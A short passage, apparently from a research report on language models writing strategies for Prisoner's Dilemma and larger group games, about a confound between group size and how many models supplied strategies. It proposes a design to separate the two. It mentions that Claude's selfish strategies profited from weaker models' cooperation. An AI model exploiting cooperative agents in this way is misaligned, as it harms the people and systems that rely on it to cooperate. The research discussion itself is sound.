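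The studies differ in how many models supplied the strategies as well as in group size, and nobody has yet separated the two effects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma simulations, all the strategies in a population came from one model. In the larger games, strategies from several models played each other, so Claude's selfish strategies could profit from the cooperation of weaker ones. Researchers could separate the effects by running the larger simulation with pairs, groups of four and groups of 64, testing each size once with a single model and once with all of them.
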